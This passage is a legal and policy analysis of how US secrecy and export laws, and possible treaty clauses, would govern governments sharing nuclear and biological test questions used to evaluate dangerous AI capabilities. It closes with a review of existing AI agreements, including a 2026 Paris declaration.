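For nuclear items, the next instrument is an agreement for cooperation. The 1958 agreement probably covers Britain already. For other countries, the most promising provision is section 144(d) of the Atomic Energy Act, which allows exchanges of Restricted Data necessary to verify a treaty. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the official print of the statute on govinfo, describes this power as "in addition to" the older routes for sharing with allies, so the recipient does not need its own nuclear weapons or a role in American defense plans.

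The United States could use this power in two steps. It would first join a treaty that restricts AI models able to help with nuclear weapons. It would then make an agreement for cooperation with another member so the two could check whether a model exceeded the treaty's limit. The agreement would still need the President's finding and the usual review by Congress.

If a score were enough to verify the treaty, a lawyer could argue that sharing the questions is not "necessary" under the provision. The provision also refers to verifying a "treaty", and elsewhere the Act distinguishes treaties from other agreements that Congress approves. An AI pact that never went to the Senate as a treaty might not qualify. The power also excludes international secretariats. If the other nation had no nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still forbid sharing an item that would help it build one.

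### When the Atomic Energy Act gives way to a treaty

A treaty could go further than an agreement for cooperation. Under section 121 of the Act, as published on govinfo, any provision of the Act has no force or effect "to the extent and during the time that it conflicts" with an international arrangement made after August 30, 1954. The section only suspends the conflicting provision, so the secrecy rules would apply again in full if the treaty ended.

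The Act's definition of an international arrangement covers "any international agreement hereafter approved by the Congress or any treaty", while the agreement or treaty is in force. An AI pact could therefore qualify if the Senate consents to it as a treaty by a two-thirds vote, or if both houses approve it by ordinary majorities. An agreement that the President makes alone does not qualify. The definition also expressly excludes agreements for cooperation, so the United States and Britain cannot override the Act just by rewriting their 1958 agreement.

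A general AI treaty would probably not trigger section 121. If its members promised to "cooperate in testing advanced models and exchange relevant information", the United States could keep that promise with unclassified tests, so the treaty would not conflict with the Act. American courts also try to read statutes and treaties so that they don't conflict. To trigger section 121, the treaty would need to state plainly that members may share secret nuclear information.

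A vaguer treaty could still have some effect through section 122, which requires the government to give "maximum effect" to the policies in an international arrangement when it carries out its functions under the Act. The Department of Energy decides what to declassify, so an official there could cite a treaty policy favoring shared testing as a reason to release a borderline test question. Section 122 would not authorize anyone to send Restricted Data abroad.

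Another provision of the Act could permit sharing, but it is probably too narrow for AI. The ban on exchanging Restricted Data applies only until an international arrangement sets up "effective and enforceable" safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy, according to the U.S. Code. Congress wrote similar language in 1946, when diplomats were discussing international control of all atomic energy. A treaty that kept chatbots from explaining how to build bombs could hardly count as such a safeguard, because it would leave thousands of warheads in place.

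Section 121 also suspends only provisions of the Atomic Energy Act, not the export statutes or the Espionage Act, so a toxin item would face the same restrictions even if a treaty triggered it.

### Treaties that take effect without a new law

A self-executing treaty becomes domestic law in the United States as soon as it enters into force. Any other treaty binds the country toward foreign governments, but American courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a law to implement it. Both kinds need the Senate's consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018) explains, but that consent doesn't determine which kind a treaty is.

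The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. Officials had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held six to three that they did not have to, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as an instruction to judges. It also held that the President could not turn the promise into domestic law on his own.

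An AI treaty in which members "undertake to share test items" would probably not override US secrecy and export control laws by itself. An American official who relied on it to share test items could be prosecuted under those laws, even though the United States had promised to share them.

That official could also argue that section 121 itself puts a conflicting treaty into effect, because Congress has already decided that the Atomic Energy Act yields to treaties. But a promise to change the law later does not conflict with current law. Courts do not seem to have settled how the two rules interact. The safest course is to write a treaty clause that takes effect immediately and also pass a statute.

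In Britain, a treaty never changes domestic law without an Act of Parliament. But British officials may disclose government secrets as part of their duties, so Britain would need less new legislation to permit sharing. France's constitution ranks a ratified treaty above ordinary statutes, provided the other party also applies it.

### The chemical weapons law as a model

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and American companies began filing the treaty's required declarations only in 2000. If an AI treaty took as long to implement, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

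The 1998 act is still a good model because it deals with the same conflict between foreign inspection and secrecy. It sets out how inspectors enter private sites, with a warrant if the owner refuses. It exempts companies' confidential information from public records requests, but lets the government share it with the OPCW and other member states as the Convention provides. Officials who leak it can go to prison. If an international inspector discloses a company's secrets, the company can seek compensation from the US government, which can then try to recover the money.

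The act also protects the government's own secrets. It lets the President refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it bars sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to foreign laboratories. The export rules repeat this limit by excluding such samples from GOV.

An implementing act for shared AI tests would need to do at least the following:

1. add the treaty's testing body to the recipients that the Atomic Energy Act allows;
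2. direct the Commerce and State departments to write matching export exemptions;
3. protect authorized officials from prosecution under the Espionage Act as well as the Atomic Energy Act;
4. keep foreign test items out of reach of freedom of information requests;
5. punish leaks and compensate companies for them.

OpenAI has already asked for something close to the fourth provision. Lehane proposed exempting sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily share with CAISI from such requests. In the letter, he also wanted CAISI to guard against "burdensome international regulations", so a company that favors easier testing might not support a treaty.

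### Sample clauses

A treaty on shared tests could include clauses like these, in plain words:

1. *Authority to share.* No law of a member on secrecy or exports, including laws on nuclear weapons information, prevents its designated authority from giving a test item to another member or to the secretariat for testing under this treaty. This clause takes effect as domestic law when the treaty enters into force.
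2. *Equivalent markings.* The recipient gives each item the marking listed in the annex as equal to the sender's, and protects it at least as well as its own information with that marking.
3. *Control by the originating state.* The recipient does not copy an item, pass it on, or use it for anything but testing without the sender's written consent. The same applies to transcripts and notes that contain its content.
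4. *Immunity.* No member prosecutes or fines a person for a disclosure that this treaty allows. The head of the secretariat may lift a staff member's immunity after a leak.
5. *National security.* A member may refuse to share an item if sharing would endanger its essential security. It must announce the refusal and offer a score or a stand-in test instead.
6. *Non-proliferation.* Nothing in this treaty permits a transfer that would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention.

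The first clause gives a government authority, not companies, the power to share. A company would still need that authority's approval but would deal with one office instead of several. The clause also avoids the weaker wording "members may share", because a lawyer could argue that a permission doesn't conflict with a ban if a member can obey both by sharing nothing.

The immunity clause has to include a way to lift immunity, or a secretariat employee could sell a test without fear of prosecution. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for serious breaches of confidentiality.

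### Testing the clauses on two items

In one example, a scientist at an American weapons laboratory wrote a nuclear test item that asks why a bomb component works as it does and includes a confirmed answer. In another, an American company wrote a biological item, a private question about producing ricin, with a longer version about using it as a weapon.

| Clause | Nuclear item | Biological item |
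|---|---|---|
| Authority to share | Overrides the Atomic Energy Act, with help from section 121 | Section 121 does not help; the clause must override the export rules itself, or agencies must amend them |
| Equivalent markings | Workable, though few states have an exact match for Restricted Data | Poor fit, because the item is unclassified; the annex needs a new marking |
| Originating state's control | Washington decides on every further transfer | The company owns the item, so the government needs its consent first |
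| Immunity | Must cover the Espionage Act too | Must cover civil export penalties, which require no intent |
| National security | Washington would probably refuse often | Refusal less likely for production than for weapons use |
| Non-proliferation | Bars release to staff from states without nuclear weapons if it would help build one | Bars help with making a weapon, for every recipient |

The clauses would do little to help share the nuclear item. Britain can probably receive it already, and the last clause would keep it from most of the secretariat's staff. Deleting that clause would not help, because a new AI treaty with some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not cancel the duties the United States owes to the rest. To end those duties, the United States would have to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or persuade the other members to amend it.

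The biological item benefits more, because a Brazilian official at the secretariat could see the production question without an American license for each item. The longer version could count as assistance with a weapon under the Biological Weapons Convention, so it would need careful review and might have to stay in its home country.

Transcripts create a further problem for the clause on originating states. If a British question goes to an American model, the transcript contains both British and American information, and each government could claim the right to decide who sees it. The treaty should require both to agree, even though this gives each a veto over the other's evidence.

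### Reporting scores instead of sharing tests

A treaty could avoid most of these problems with a clause that transfers no test items:

*Each member tests the covered models it can lawfully use, with its own secret questions. For each model it reports the overall score, whether the model passed the agreed limit, and the number of questions. It also reports how a set of agreed reference models did on the same test.*

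An overall score would rarely be controlled information or Restricted Data. An official could still classify it as an ordinary government secret, for example because it reveals that a public model can help design a bomb. The same government can decide to release it, so the obstacle is more political than legal.

Some designers might want members to exchange encrypted copies of their tests, to be opened only if there is a dispute. The export rules would allow this for unclassified items until the recipient decrypted them, but the Atomic Energy Act has no similar exemption. Sending encrypted Restricted Data to a foreign government could still count as transmitting it, and the recipient could keep the file until it found a way to break the encryption.

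Publishing a digital fingerprint of the test is safer. The state adds a long random number *r* to its test *T*, uses a standard formula to calculate a short string *H(T, r)* from both, and publishes that string as the fingerprint. Anyone who later receives *T* and *r* can repeat the calculation and confirm that the state has not changed the test. Nobody can realistically work backward from the fingerprint to the questions. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the wording of a short test and check whether the fingerprint matched.

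The fingerprint doesn't show that the questions are any good, or that the state reported the score honestly. Reference models would help with the first problem. They should be open models, which every member can run on its own secure computers. Suppose two states get these results on the same four models:

| Reference model | State A's secret test | State B's secret test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
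| 2 | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 66% |
| 4 | 80% | 78% |

The tests rank the models in the same order, which suggests that the tests measure something similar. The results also give a rough way to convert scores from one test to the other. If a new model scores 75 percent on State A's test, halfway between models 3 and 4, it should score about 72 percent on State B's. A real treaty would need far more than four models, and two tests can give matching results while both measure the wrong thing.

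Small tests also add noise. The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of independent questions and *p* is the true accuracy. For 100 questions and a score near 62 percent, this is about 5 percentage points, so if a model got 62 percent on one state's test and 70 percent on another's, the gap could easily be chance. A treaty that restricted models above a fixed score would need tests with hundreds of questions, or a wide margin around the limit.

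Dishonest reports are the hardest problem. A state has an obvious reason to report a low score for its own leading developer. Reference models would not expose this, because the state could report those results truthfully and lie only about its own developer's model. At least one other member would have to test the same model, which is easy if the model is open but brings back the export rules that the clause was meant to avoid if it is closed. The remaining options are a jointly guarded computer behind an information barrier, or a reviewer whom both sides trust. For American nuclear questions, that reviewer could be a British weapons scientist, though a country such as China might not trust someone from a close American ally.

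### What draft treaties and the Paris Call contain

Existing AI agreements and proposals mostly do not address sharing weapons tests. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on AI and human rights. It encourages members to exchange information, but they do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and national defense is outside its scope. It would not authorize an American official to share a weapons test.

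*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used in training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. Members would not need a weapons test to decide which training runs to forbid, so the central limits would avoid most of the secrecy problem. But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. As training methods improve, a model trained below the limit could gain capabilities that only larger models have today.

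The most recent international text is the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026. It comes closer to shared weapons testing than the other two. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signers to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with common standards and tools. They give particular attention to misuse, including the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear kinds. They also want the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to help make test methods and results more comparable.

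The signers promise to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, in a standard format. They also plan a public repository that could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results. This would suit stand-in tests, which become easier to share once they are public. But the declaration does not define "non-sensitive", and its only confidential channels are for whistleblowers, so it gives governments no channel for sharing the questions and answers they cannot publish. Developers agree to support independent testing "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so the declaration does not oblige them to admit a foreign tester.

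The signers do not seem to have planned a new testing body either. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes the common framework as building on existing ones. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks teeth, and the text sets no shared limits on risk.

Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories of the declaration, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, including Britain and Japan. The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. An American signature would not have changed the law on nuclear test items. The declaration is not a treaty and Congress has not approved it, so section 121 of the Atomic Energy Act would not let it override the Act.
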